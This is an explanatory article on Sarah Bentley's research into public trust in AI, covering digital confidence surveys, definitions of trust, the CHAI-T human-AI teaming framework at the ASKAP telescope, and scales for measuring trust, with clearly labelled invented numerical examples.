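# Sarah Vivienne Bentley on public trust in AI and people's relationships with it

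## Bentley's approach and the meaning of trust in AI

Sarah Vivienne Bentley is a social psychologist at the University of Queensland, in Brisbane, who studies how people's social circumstances shape their experience of technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). She did much of her work on AI at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, where she and her colleagues surveyed Australians about their confidence with digital technology and their views of AI. Other CSIRO researchers studied how people come to trust an AI system they work alongside. Trust matters to both lines of research, but people use the word for a belief about a system, a general liking, a habit of use and even a quality of the software itself.

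Bentley came to psychology from digital product design. CSIRO's staff profile lists a communications degree from the University of Westminster in 1993, then jobs in Britain as a multimedia project manager at the publisher Dorling Kindersley and as an interactive product manager at VideoNetworks. She then spent twelve years in France as a freelance communication consultant. She finished a psychology degree at the Open University in 2015 and a doctorate at the University of Queensland in 2019, where she trained with a research team studying social identity and groups. As a research fellow there, she led development of an online tool that measures how group life affects a person's psychological functioning. She later joined Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm, to work on responsible AI.

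She has since returned to Queensland. Her University of Queensland profile, *Dr Sarah Bentley*, lists her as a research fellow in the School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, an unusual place for a social psychologist.

### The social identity approach

Bentley describes herself as a psychologist "in the social identity tradition". The social identity approach is the view that the groups people belong to shape how they think, feel and act. Her fullest recent statement of it is *The Application of a Social Identity Approach* (Bentley, 2025), an essay on social sustainability that uses digital farming as a case study. In it, she argues that planners who want fairer and more cohesive societies need a way to measure how people take on the values of the groups around them. A social identity, as she defines it, can rest on any psychological alignment with other people, whether through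 gender, age, family, a job or a common goal.

The founding evidence comes from laboratory experiments in the early 1970s by Henri Tajfel, one of the theory's originators. He split people into groups at random but told them the groups were based on something such as their guesses at the number of dots on a page. Participants then shared out points between members of their own group and members of the other. They favoured their own group, although they had never dealt with its members and gained nothing personally from its success. Critics argue that self-interest can explain most of this, since participants may have expected their fellow members to return the favour. Defenders reply that this expectation only makes sense once people have sorted themselves into groups, which is what the theory set out to explain.

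Later researchers added an account of why different identities guide a person at different moments. Bentley gives the example of a lawyer who drops her daughter at kindergarten. The woman leaves her suit jacket in the car, puts on running shoes and carries the child in on her hip, thinking and acting as a mother. Half an hour later she walks into her law firm in heels with a briefcase, and she perceives, speaks and behaves as a lawyer. Her personality is the same in both places, but the setting changes which identity comes to mind (psychologists call this accessibility) and which one is useful (fit).

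The same example applies to AI. If someone asks the woman about chatbots at the kindergarten gate, she may think of what her daughter will grow up talking to. At the office, she may think of a tool that drafts contracts, or of the junior colleagues it could replace. If the approach is right, both answers are sincere, and a researcher who treats either one as her fixed opinion of AI has an incomplete picture.

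Psychologists in this tradition often explain seemingly individual behaviour in terms of groups. Bentley cites Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher's reinterpretation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Haslam and Reicher argued that people conformed only when social identification was very high, whereas the usual interpretation is that people obey authority blindly. Bentley also says that how strongly a person identifies with a group predicts trust, among other outcomes. That evidence comes from human groups, so researchers have to test whether it applies to trust in machines.

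This approach raises several questions about AI that a study testing one person at a time with one system would probably miss. One is who feels entitled to an opinion about AI at all. Bentley and her co-authors reported in CSIRO's *Digital divide AI* that women, older people and people on lower pay had less confidence with digital technology, and that less confident people felt less positive about AI. A laboratory study would tend to treat such differences as noise between participants.

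Trust in AI may also depend on the institutions behind it. In Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, confidence in the institutions that regulate, introduce and promote AI was among the strongest correlates of young people's trust in it, according to *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making among Arab youth* (2026). The paper's explanation is that people who cannot check a complex system themselves rely on the credibility of whoever vouches for it. The finding is a correlation, and trusting people may trust both the institutions and AI. Even so, measuring the software's accuracy would not reveal this link.

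Another question is whether an AI system can count as a member of the group. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (2025), a conceptual article, describes online communities, such as those around the companion chatbot Replika, where users may say "we" and include the bot. According to the article, people in classrooms and work teams sometimes treat an AI system as a symbolic member, less than a human but more than a tool. If so, the favouritism that Tajfel found might in principle extend to software. The article proposes a framework and does not measure how often people treat AI this way.

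At CSIRO, Bentley led a project on the social dynamics of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images on request. CSIRO's *Generative AI* page is based on the premise that nobody can build and deploy AI inclusively without understanding the social dynamics that will shape its use.

### Whose work is whose

Bentley's papers on AI mostly concern awareness, confidence and belief. She wrote *The digital divide in action* (2024), the survey behind the findings on digital confidence, with Claire Naughtin, Melanie McGrath, Jessica Irons and Patrick Cooper. She wrote *Seeing is believing* (2026), on differences in awareness of AI across society, with David Evans, and *Socio-contextual barriers in AI adoption* (2026) with Evans and McGrath. She also co-wrote a 2024 paper on public trust in disruptive science and technology with Rod McCrea, who led the work, and three others.

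*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful account of trust in AI from Bentley's circle, though Bentley is not an author. It reviews the psychology of trust, then proposes a framework for teams of people and AI systems. McGrath's co-authors are Andreas Duenser, Justine Lacey and Cécile Paris, all of CSIRO. The models of trust that the paper reviews are older than any of the circle's work.

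### What trust consists of

McGrath and colleagues collect seven definitions of trust, published between 1967 and 2004, and find that they converge on five features: an expectation, a specific party, that party's future actions, a good outcome for the person who trusts, and a situation of risk. The convergence is loose, since by their own coding all seven definitions include an expectation and a good outcome, but only three mention future actions and only two have all five features.

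A grain grower who uses an AI tool to decide when to spray her crop against disease expects that particular tool to pick the right week and the crop to be better for it. She also stands to lose a season's income if the tool is wrong. If she could check the forecast herself without effort or expense, she would do that, and without the risk there would be little left to call trust. Trust in this sense also requires a specific party. Someone who tells a pollster whether they trust "AI" has no particular system in mind, or has several, so the answer may be closer to a general mood about technology.

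The two definitions with all five features differ on one point, whether trust is a willingness or an attitude. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See, writing about automated machines in 2004, defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty. A willingness is closer to action than an attitude is. Trust here means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on positive expectations of what it will do, which keeps Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's emphasis on vulnerability.

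In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, trust depends partly on trust propensity, a person's general tendency to trust others, and partly on how trustworthy the other party appears. They divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence at the task in question. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is having that person's interests at heart, usually with some feeling of attachment or loyalty. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, an agronomist might know crop disease thoroughly and never lie, yet not much care whether a particular grower stays in business.

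The division has held up fairly well. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and found that propensity and perceived trustworthiness affect trust independently, even though they correlate. Other researchers found that the weight of each quality changes with how much people depend on one another. A 2020 study based partly on interviews added predictability and transparency to the list.

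This is hard to apply to a machine because benevolence seems to require intentions. Lee and See therefore redefine each quality so that a machine could have it. Ability becomes performance, meaning how reliable, accurate and predictable the system is now and has been in the past. The grower can judge this from last season's forecasts. Integrity becomes process, meaning whether the way the system works suits the situation and the user's goals. A tool with an excellent record on irrigated wheat may use a method that makes no sense on her dry paddocks. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning what the designer intended the system to do, so here she is judging the makers rather than the machine. If the tool comes from a company that sells the spray, she has reason to question their intentions.

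The match between integrity and process is the weakest of these, since fitting a user's goals doesn't require principles, and a system could even fit them perfectly because it has none. Some later researchers stopped trying to translate the human qualities and instead listed features of the technology that affect trust. But purpose is a useful addition for anyone with Bentley's interests, because it makes trust in an AI system depend partly on trust in people and companies. That fits the Arab survey's finding about institutions.

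Users may not clearly separate a machine from its maker. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (2026) describes two rival hypotheses. The first, known as Computers Are Social Actors, is that people attribute human traits such as gender and emotion to computers and respond to them much as they respond to other people. The second, the Unique Agent Hypothesis, is that people use separate mental schemas for humans and artificial agents, so trust in one need not resemble trust in the other. There is evidence for both. To the extent that the first is right, a user may take a chatbot's warm manner for benevolence and never ask what its designers wanted.

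### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and attitude

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a system and its builders that would justify trusting them. A user's trust depends on their impression of those qualities, and that impression can be wrong. A company can raise trust by improving its product, or by giving the same product a friendlier voice.

Reliance means acting on a system's output. Most models of trust in automation treat reliance as the main result of trust, and often it is, but people also rely on things they do not trust. The grower might follow the tool because her insurer requires it. She might also trust the tool but never use it, because her neighbour sprays for both of them.

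Surveys can detect the difference between trust and reliance if they ask about each separately. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Melbourne Business School and the consulting firm KPMG asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about all three topics. According to Stockhead's news report on the Australian results, *Australians less trusting of AI than most countries*, 57 per cent rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, which would be odd if trust and reliance were the same thing. The figure shows why a low national level of trust is poor grounds for assuming that people are careful, though not that those who skip the check distrust what they use. Some of them presumably trust it too much, and others may lack the time or ability to judge it.

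A favourable attitude is vaguer than either. The grower may think AI will be good for farming without being willing to risk this year's crop on one tool. CSIRO reported that Bentley's survey found a link between digital confidence and feeling positive about AI. This does not by itself show that confident people trust a given system more, or that they would be right to.

Whether they would be right depends on whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can actually do in the task at hand. Over-trust exceeds what the system can do, and under-trust falls short of it. *Who Gets More Trust* defines automation bias as over-reliance on AI even when it is incorrect. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human advice over a more accurate algorithm. Over-trust and under-trust are the obvious possible causes of these two behaviours, respectively, but neither behaviour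 proves that trust is badly calibrated, because reliance is distinct from trust.

The words "in the task at hand" matter in that definition. Suppose the spraying tool is accurate in ordinary seasons and poor in drought, because its makers had few drought years to train it on. A grower who trusts it equally in both has calibrated trust in an ordinary season but over-trusts it in a drought. If she then loses a crop and gives up the tool, she under-trusts it once ordinary seasons return.

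## How digital confidence shapes attitudes to AI

People can calibrate their trust in an AI system only by getting to know it, but most have a view of AI long before then. In a 2024 survey of 303 people, Bentley and four co-authors investigated where these general views come from. They concluded in *The digital divide in action*, published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, that feelings about older technology, such as phones and the internet, "spill over" into how people see AI.

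### What digital confidence measures

The survey starts from the digital divide, the gap between people who can access, afford and use digital technology well and those who cannot. Researchers originally defined it by who had a computer and an internet connection. In their public article for CSIRO, Bentley and Naughtin describe a longer process in which poor access leaves people unfamiliar with technology, and that unfamiliarity wears down their confidence. They then disengage and eventually think of themselves as not "digitally capable", by which point giving them a laptop may not change much.

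Bentley and colleagues measured digital confidence, which combines a person's awareness of digital technology, familiarity with it and sense of competence in using it. Someone might know that online banking exists (awareness) and have watched their daughter use it (familiarity), but still feel unable to pay a bill that way (low sense of competence).

People rated themselves, so the measure captures how capable they feel, which can differ from how capable they are. An office worker who is quick with spreadsheets may think she is hopeless with computers, and a confident manager may fall for phishing emails. Self-ratings suit the spill-over argument, which is about feelings, but the survey can't show whether better skills would make anyone keener on AI.

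The term "digital confidence" appeared before the survey in *The COVID Connection*, a study from the pandemic. The study linked low digital confidence to more physical symptoms of anxiety and a poorer understanding of the crisis, even after the researchers accounted for other measures of vulnerability. This is some reason to think confidence is more than a stand-in for being old or poor, although the two studies may not have measured it in the same way.

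Bentley's team ran their survey in late 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. Participants rated their digital confidence before commenting on their hopes, fears and expectations about AI. This order could have affected their answers, since someone who has just admitted to feeling lost with technology may describe AI more gloomily than if AI had come up first.

### Who felt less confident

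Women, older people and lower-paid people were among the less confident groups, as were people with less digital access and people with lower digital well-being. Digital well-being usually refers to how people's use of technology makes them feel. These groups overlap, so the patterns may share a cause. For example, many older people have retired on lower incomes, and women earn less than men on average.

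*Changing Technology Use, Confidence, and Support Needs Among Older Adults*, a study of retirement villages in the United Kingdom, also found that men reported significantly higher confidence with technology than women did. The researchers' explanation is that women of that generation more often had less schooling, took career breaks to care for others and worked in lower-status jobs, so many were not working in offices when computers became common there. Some of the women they interviewed had come across technology at work by chance, for instance when a shop chose them for training on its computerised tills. The researchers suggest that even this kind of chance exposure may be enough to build lasting confidence.

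The social identity approach offers another explanation. If women learn from the people around them that technology is a male subject, they may rate themselves below men who are no more skilled. If so, the gap should shrink when a woman answers with her profession in mind, for example as an engineer. If the cause is decades of missed practice, the identity she has in mind should matter much less. A single self-rating can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both could be partly right.

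### How confidence moderates the effect of experience

The paper's main statistical result is that digital confidence moderated the link between people's experience of everyday AI and their general attitudes to AI. This means the link varied with people's level of digital confidence.

A standard way to write this is:

attitude = a + b(experience) + c(confidence) + d(experience × confidence)

Suppose a researcher scores experience and confidence as distances from the average, so that zero means average. Then *a* is the expected attitude of someone average on both. For a person of average confidence, *b* is how much attitude changes with each extra point of experience, and for a person of average experience, *c* is how much it changes with each extra point of confidence. The number *d* measures moderation, since an extra point of experience goes with a change in attitude of b + d(confidence).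 If *d* is zero, that change is the same for everybody and there is no moderation.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the sign of d changes the expected attitude of people one point below or above average. Attitude runs from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), and experience means how much everyday AI a person has used. The table uses a = 4, b = 0.3 and c = 0.4 throughout, first with d = 0.2 and then with d = −0.2.

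| Invented example | Little experience, d = 0.2 | Much experience, d = 0.2 | Little experience, d = −0.2 | Much experience, d = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| High confidence | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

When *d* is positive, experience raises confident people's scores from 3.9 to 4.9, but unconfident people's scores only from 3.5 to 3.7. The gap between the two groups is therefore 0.4 points among people with little experience and 1.2 points among people with much. When *d* is negative, experience makes more difference to unconfident people. Those with little experience are wary, but those who have used AI a good deal score only 0.4 points below confident people with similar experience.

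The survey's simpler finding, that more confident people felt more positive about AI, would hold in both halves of the table, since confident people are 0.8 points more positive on average in each. That finding describes *c*, whereas moderation is about *d*, which matters more for the digital divide. If the numbers reflect cause and effect, a positive *d* means that the spread of AI into everyday life will widen the gap between the two groups, and a negative *d* means that it will narrow it. The public article gives no coefficients and doesn't mention the moderation result, so readers can't tell from it which to expect.

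The interpretation also depends on what "experience" means. If it means how well a person's encounters with AI have gone, rather than how many they have had, then a positive *d* means that confident people's general view of AI depends more on how those encounters went. An unconfident person might put a good result down to luck. That would be a more psychological finding, and we could learn little from it about what happens when people use AI more.

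A sample of 303 is adequate for estimating a simple correlation but rather small for testing moderation. If the sample showed a correlation of 0.3 between confidence and attitude, the true value would probably lie between about 0.19 and 0.40. The estimate of *d* is less certain because multiplying two imperfect scores compounds their errors. If each scale had a reliability of 0.8 (where 1 means no random error) and the two were unrelated, the reliability of their product would be only about 0.64. In practice, confidence and experience probably go together, so few people will have low confidence and a lot of experience, yet the estimate of *d* depends heavily on people like them.

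### How much the survey can support

The paper's abstract describes the sample as a diverse online community. The public article calls it "a representative selection of hundreds of Australian adults", wording that the business site SmartCompany reprinted in *Will AI help bridge the ‘digital divide’ or make it worse?* (2024). A diverse sample is not necessarily representative, because it can include many kinds of people without matching their proportions in the population. Matching those proportions normally requires some way of reaching everybody.

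Online surveys can't reach people who are offline, who presumably have the lowest digital confidence of all. Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues (2025), in *Australia is facing an ‘AI divide’, new national survey shows*, stress that their own sample, unlike those of online surveys of AI use, includes people who don't use the internet or would struggle to fill in an online form. Even the least confident members of an online community were confident enough to join it. The link that Bentley's team found may well hold among people who are online, but extending it to the people excluded by the digital divide, who are the reason for the research, requires assuming that it holds for them too.

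The survey is also correlational, so it cannot show that confidence causes a warmer view of AI. Age, education or type of job might affect both. *Digital Health Competence and Attitudes Toward AI Among Health Care Professionals* found that professionals with higher digital competence were more likely to have a positive attitude to AI than a negative one, even after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. So those two factors probably don't explain the whole link. But health professionals are a narrow group, and the study didn't adjust for other things that might matter, such as the kind of work each person did.

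Bentley's team proposed that digital confidence shapes attitudes to AI, but AI may also affect people's confidence. In a British poll reported in Good Things Foundation's *New research reveals Britain’s AI confidence gap risks leaving millions left behind* (2025), 38 per cent of adults said they felt less confident about going online since the rise of AI tools. People don't always explain their own changes of mind accurately, and the charity campaigns on digital inclusion. The poll is still some evidence that AI affects confidence, and the two effects could easily reinforce each other.

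The survey measured attitudes to AI, not trust in it, and later writers have not always distinguished the two. Currie, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the moderation finding accurately in the literature review of *Evaluating a large language model-powered system for semi-structured interview in health research*. In the next sentence, they write that negative digital experiences "further diminish trust" and feed a cycle of exclusion. That may be true, but a one-off survey of attitudes can't establish a causal claim about trust.

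### Whether knowing more means liking AI more

Other studies have mostly also found that people who are comfortable with technology have more positive views of AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a paper on American attitudes, reviews several examples. In German studies by Said and colleagues, people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits in it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that graduate students in computing and analytics were more positive about AI than the American public and more likely to support its use. Neither comparison isolates the effect of knowledge; for example, people who choose a computing degree probably already liked computers.

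The link between knowledge and attitudes is less clear when researchers separate kinds of knowledge. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants judged whether particular uses of AI were acceptable. Those with a better understanding of AI ethics found them somewhat less acceptable, in both personal and professional settings. The researchers also combined awareness of AI, use of it and ability to evaluate it into one skills score, a mix fairly similar to Bentley's digital confidence. For personal uses of AI, that score had almost no link with acceptance, though more skilled people were surer of their judgments.

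The effects in that study are small, and skill with AI is narrower than confidence with digital technology in general. Even so, the study shows why a negative view of AI need not result from exclusion. Some people are wary because they feel shut out, and others because they have read about biased hiring software. Across both groups combined, more confident people can still be more enthusiastic on average.

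Tully and colleagues reported in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy were *more* receptive to AI, perhaps because it seemed magical to them. This conflicts with Bentley's survey less than it appears to. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reanalysed one of their studies tool by tool and concluded that it was not clean evidence for a general tendency. The study's clearest result was that less literate consumers were more likely to have tried several of the less common AI products, and someone can try a product once without approving of AI. The reanalysis also raises the question of whether "AI receptivity" is one thing or several, and the same doubt applies to "attitudes to AI".

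### Spill-over and who uses AI in Australia

Bentley and Naughtin warn that existing forms of digital exclusion are "likely to spill over" into people's perceptions, attitudes and experiences with AI unless governments and designers deal with them. The best Australian data for checking this came out the following year in the Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (2025). The Index scores Australians on access, affordability and Digital Ability, which covers skills, literacies, knowledge and confidence. Its 2024 fieldwork drew on 3,065 respondents to a national survey and about 2,800 First Nations respondents in two related projects. The researchers asked about generative AI for the first time.

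They found that 45.6 per cent of Australians had recently used a generative AI tool. Much of the variation in use is consistent with the spill-over argument. Among people aged 18 to 34, 69.1 per cent had used one, compared with 15.5 per cent of those aged 65 to 74 and 10.6 per cent of those aged 75 and over. The oldest group also has by far the lowest Digital Ability score, at 41.5 out of 100 against a national score of 73.6. Use was below average among people with disability (33.9 per cent) and First Nations people (36.6 per cent). It was 62 per cent among people with a bachelor's degree and 37.2 per cent among those whose education ended with high school.

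Other results fit this pattern less well. Among people who speak a language other than English at home, 58.8 per cent used generative AI, compared with 41.4 per cent of those who speak only English. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index team suggest that better translation may be the reason, but the comparison doesn't account for the possibility that these respondents are younger or more likely to be studying. Digital inclusion also generally falls with distance from the cities, yet 19 per cent of generative AI users in remote areas had turned to a chatbot for conversation or social connection, compared with 7.7 per cent in metropolitan areas. In both cases, people seem to have taken up AI because it met a need, whatever their level of digital inclusion.

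Need could also explain much of the pattern that does fit. Students had the highest rate of AI use of any group, at 78.9 per cent, and professionals (67.9 per cent) were far more likely to use it than labourers (31.8 per cent) or machinery operators (26.7 per cent). A student writing an essay has more use for a text generator than a crane driver does, however confident the driver is with computers. To separate the effects of need and confidence, researchers would have to compare people of similar age, schooling and occupation who differ in confidence. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index report doesn't make that comparison, because it breaks AI use down by social group but not by Digital Ability score.

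Whether people use AI is a poor guide to how they feel about it. The same report found that nearly half of Australians had used an AI tool, but it also cites studies in which Australians express mistrust and fear of these tools. Spill-over in attitudes and spill-over in use are therefore separate claims. Bentley's survey is evidence for spill-over in attitudes and the Index is evidence for spill-over in use, but neither shows that one leads to the other.

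Hegarty and colleagues describe how the gap could sustain itself. AI makes scams and fake images more convincing, which can reduce the confidence of people who already had little, and they may then withdraw from both AI and useful services. Something similar already happens online, where 24.4 per cent of Australians aged 75 and over limit their internet access because they worry about scams. Some of that caution is surely sensible, since ignoring unexpected messages can protect an older person's savings, even if it means missing a few genuine ones.

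There is also a little evidence that people with low digital confidence need not reject AI. Currie and colleagues built an AI system that interviews people about their health and tried it with 28 caregivers of children with asthma in subsidised housing in Washington, DC. Participants varied in how comfortable they were with technology, but they reported that the system was easy to use and liked its non-judgmental tone. The researchers had designed it with community partners, and one of them sat in on each session to give technical help. This was a small pilot under favourable conditions, so it shows only that a good first encounter is possible.

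A stronger test of spill-over would be to raise some people's digital confidence and measure whether their views of AI change. Rural Women Online, a digital skills program in regional Victoria, improved participants' confidence and their awareness of online safety, according to an evaluation by the Index team. In a similar evaluation, researchers could ask women about AI before and after the course, and ask the same questions of women still waiting for a place. The comparison could show whether confidence changes attitudes to AI or is only correlated with them.

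## How trust forms and is calibrated in human-AI teams

Someone who works with the same AI system every week can judge it by what it does, whatever they think of AI in general. McGrath and colleagues, who do not include Bentley, designed the CHAI-T (collaborative human-AI trust) framework to describe how trust develops in that situation. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the framework in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in 2025.

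The framework defines "team" narrowly, using criteria that come mostly from a 2020 review by O'Neill and colleagues. A team must have at least one person and one autonomous machine that share an objective, need each other to reach it, and each contribute something the other lacks. McGrath and colleagues add that the two must work together more than once and respond to each other's feedback over time. A translator who corrects the same system's drafts every day would meet this last requirement if her corrections change the later drafts, but a tourist who asks a chatbot for one restaurant tip would not.

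Most models of trust in automation try to predict reliance, but McGrath said in an interview with Clarke (2022) for CSIRO that her team wanted to know whether people would collaborate with a system. Someone can follow a system's advice while telling it as little as possible. CSIRO's *Trust in CINTEL*, a page from its collaborative intelligence program, lists withholding relevant information as one result of too little trust.

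### Why the framework has no fixed list of causes

CHAI-T keeps the three groups of causes of trust that earlier models used: the person, the technology and the environment. Causes in the person include expertise, self-confidence and a general tendency to trust. Bentley's concept of digital confidence would fit here too. Causes in the technology include reliability, how the system communicates and how human it seems. Causes in the environment include workload, risk and how long the team has worked together.

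Two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about how much each group matters. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled 69 correlations from ten papers. Features of the robot had an average correlation with trust of 0.24, rising to 0.34 for its performance alone. The averages for the person (0.09) and the environment (0.11) were not clearly different from zero. Ten years later, in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan and colleagues drew on 65 articles about chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms, and found that all three groups predicted trust. According to McGrath and colleagues, the strong predictors included the person's expertise and culture, the level of risk and the length of the working relationship.

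McGrath and colleagues conclude that the causes of trust depend on what people are asked to trust. A human-like appearance, for example, might affect trust in both robots and algorithms but matter more for robots. They cite a 2022 review that counted more than 470 causes of trust in AI, far too many for one usable model. They therefore recommend a separate "recipe" for each application. CSIRO has built the Trust Pantry, a searchable database of possible ingredients.

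The two meta-analyses support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. A weak link is easier to detect in 65 papers than in ten, so the results may differ partly because Kaplan's team had more data. Hancock and colleagues warned that their estimates could change as more studies appeared. Kaplan's analysis also covered robots, so the comparison isn't simply between robots and AI.

There is some more direct evidence that context matters. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* recommends that researchers who want to build trust focus on performance when users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. Even in those situations, only one of the two statistical models gave a significant result.

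### One cycle at a radio telescope

CHAI-T's structure is based on research on human teams, in which psychologists describe teamwork as a loop of inputs, mediators and outputs. The inputs are the three groups of causes. The mediators are trust and the team's working processes, such as planning and monitoring. The outputs are results, such as better collaboration or fewer errors, which become inputs to the next round. In this scheme, trust is a means to these results, so a team can have more of it than is useful.

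McGrath and colleagues' main example is a team that monitors a radio telescope for faults. CSIRO has a real project like this at ASKAP, its telescope in Western Australia. According to CSIRO's *Observing the radio sky through CINTEL*, ASKAP has 36 antennas, each with 188 receiver elements, and thousands of monitoring points. The small operations team gets more performance data than it can readily interpret. Staff sometimes discover that a recording is unusable only when they process it later, and the telescope time is lost.

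In *Collaborative Anomaly Detection in ASKAP Monitoring Data*, Wang, Harwood and colleagues describe how they divide the work between software and experts. The software compares each reading with the most similar ones on record and flags any reading without a close match. It displays the flags as a coloured grid, with a row for each subsystem and a column for each period of time. Experts weed out false alarms and look for patterns across the rows. If the cooling system and the receivers both behave oddly in the same hour, for instance, the two problems may have a common cause.

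In CHAI-T, the inputs to the first cycle would include an operator's expertise, the software's false-alarm rate and the cost of lost telescope time. The operator and the developers first plan, which includes setting expectations about what the software can detect. Once the software is running, the operator monitors progress towards the team's goals and watches for software errors. McGrath and colleagues identify this monitoring as a key point for calibrating trust, because it lets her compare what she expected with what happened. She and the software also have to coordinate so that an alert reaches her while she can still act on it.

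These processes come from a list of ten that Marks and colleagues drew up for human teams in 2001. McGrath and colleagues warn that the processes may not all apply to teams with AI. Planning and monitoring have obvious equivalents at the telescope, but it is unclear what managing a conflict with a fault detector would involve.

The cycle ends when the team finishes a "performance episode", a stretch of work with a goal and some feedback. For example, the software finds a reading it can't identify and alerts the operator, who traces it to a failing pump. That success becomes an input to the next episode. She trusts the software a little more, so she responds sooner to its next alert and perhaps spends less time double-checking it. A run of false alarms would lower her trust. She might then ignore alerts and stop giving feedback, leaving the software less chance to improve.

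Whether the ASKAP arrangement is a team by McGrath's criteria depends on whether the experts' feedback changes what the software flags. If it doesn't, the software is closer to an alarm than to a teammate. Wang and colleagues describe information flowing mostly from the software to the experts. But CSIRO says that people guide the software as it cleans the data, and that it may be possible to teach the system how its parts are connected.

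Early experiences with a system probably affect trust most. McGrath told Clarke that trust falls very rapidly when a system fails early on and is slow to rebuild. McGrath and her co-authors also cite research which found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise, whereas trust in AI without a body tends to start high and fall. The telescope's software may be an exception. It has no body, but CSIRO reports that astronomers have little trust in the effectiveness of AI systems at an early stage.

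The causes of trust may also change as a team gains experience. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a system's ability to explain itself could be critical at first and matter less once people know how well it performs. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That average could hide a strong effect in the first week and almost none a year later. Explanations can also backfire because people have limited attention for them.

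### When trust is too high or too low

According to McGrath and colleagues, people who over-trust a system stop monitoring it, and people who under-trust it waste a useful tool.

An invented example shows how much time both mistakes might waste at a telescope. Suppose that over 1,000 days the cooling system and the beamformers (the electronics that combine the receivers' signals) each develop 100 faults, never more than one a day. The software catches 95 of the cooling faults but only 60 of the beamformer faults, and it raises no false alarms. Each missed fault ruins 40 hours of observations. On days without an alert, the operator can spend an hour checking each subsystem by hand, which would reveal any fault.

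| Invented example | Faults missed | Hours lost if she never checks | Hours spent if she checks every quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling system | 5 | 200 | 905 |
| Beamformers | 40 | 1,600 | 940 |

If an hour of the operator's time is worth as much as an hour of observations, she should leave the cooling system to the software and check the beamformers herself. An operator with calibrated trust would do this, and her working time and lost observations would total 1,140 hours (200 + 940). An operator who expects the software to catch 95 per cent of faults everywhere over-trusts it on the beamformers, checks neither subsystem and loses 1,800 hours. One who expects it to catch only 60 per cent everywhere under-trusts it on cooling and checks both, which brings the total to 1,845 hours.

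The two mistakes do about the same harm here, but over-trust is harder to notice. An operator who checks everything finds only five cooling faults in 905 attempts, which gives her good reason to check less. If she checks nothing, she sees the software catch fault after fault, and she may never connect the faults it misses with the unusable recordings that turn up later. Feedback between episodes can therefore keep trust at the wrong level as well as correct it. Trust can also stay too low when an operator distrusts the software enough to switch it off, because she'll never see it improve.

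### Measuring trust in AI

To tell whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to measure it, preferably many times over the life of a team. The most common questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system is dependable", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scale works for modern AI and whether a shorter version would be enough.

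They ran four studies in 2023 with 902 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. The first two studies had 270 participants each. Everyone read a short story about one AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. The first study varied how well the system performed. For example, some participants read that the last plan the assistant recommended had poor reception and too little data, while others read that they had been happy with it. The second study varied the system's integrity, for example by having the assistant list sponsors' plans first without saying so.

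Participants reported more trust in the better system in every case. A medical diagnosis app, for example, averaged 4.66 when it performed well and 2.66 when it performed badly. Participants' general tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to these trust scores, but their tendency to trust machines predicted them better. This fits the idea that people think about humans and artificial agents differently. In the first study, however, even the tendency to trust machines made little difference when the system performed badly.

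The 12 statements fell into two related groups, five suspicious and seven favourable. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025), an experiment with 1,485 participants, also found separate factors for trust and distrust. If trust and distrust really are separate, a single average can mislead. An operator who finds the software reliable but suspects its makers' motives could get the same middling score as one with no strong opinion. McGrath and colleagues point out that the split may instead result from the wording, because the suspicious statements are also the ones scored in reverse. They still consider the overall score usable, since answers to the 12 statements were highly consistent.

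Their short version has three statements: the person is confident in the assistant, the assistant is reliable, and the person can trust it. They tested it on 182 people in a study of performance and 180 in a study of integrity, with half of each group answering the full scale. The short version separated good systems from bad ones at least as clearly as the full scale did. In the integrity study, its average rose from 2.92 for the dishonest assistant to 5.30 for the honest one, while the full scale's average rose from 3.19 to 4.79.

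McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the short version detects breaches of integrity, even though none of its statements mentions honesty. But the dishonest assistant in the story also left the customer with an overpriced plan, so people could have rated it lower because of the bad result. A fairer test would have the assistant hide its sponsors and still find the customer the best plan.

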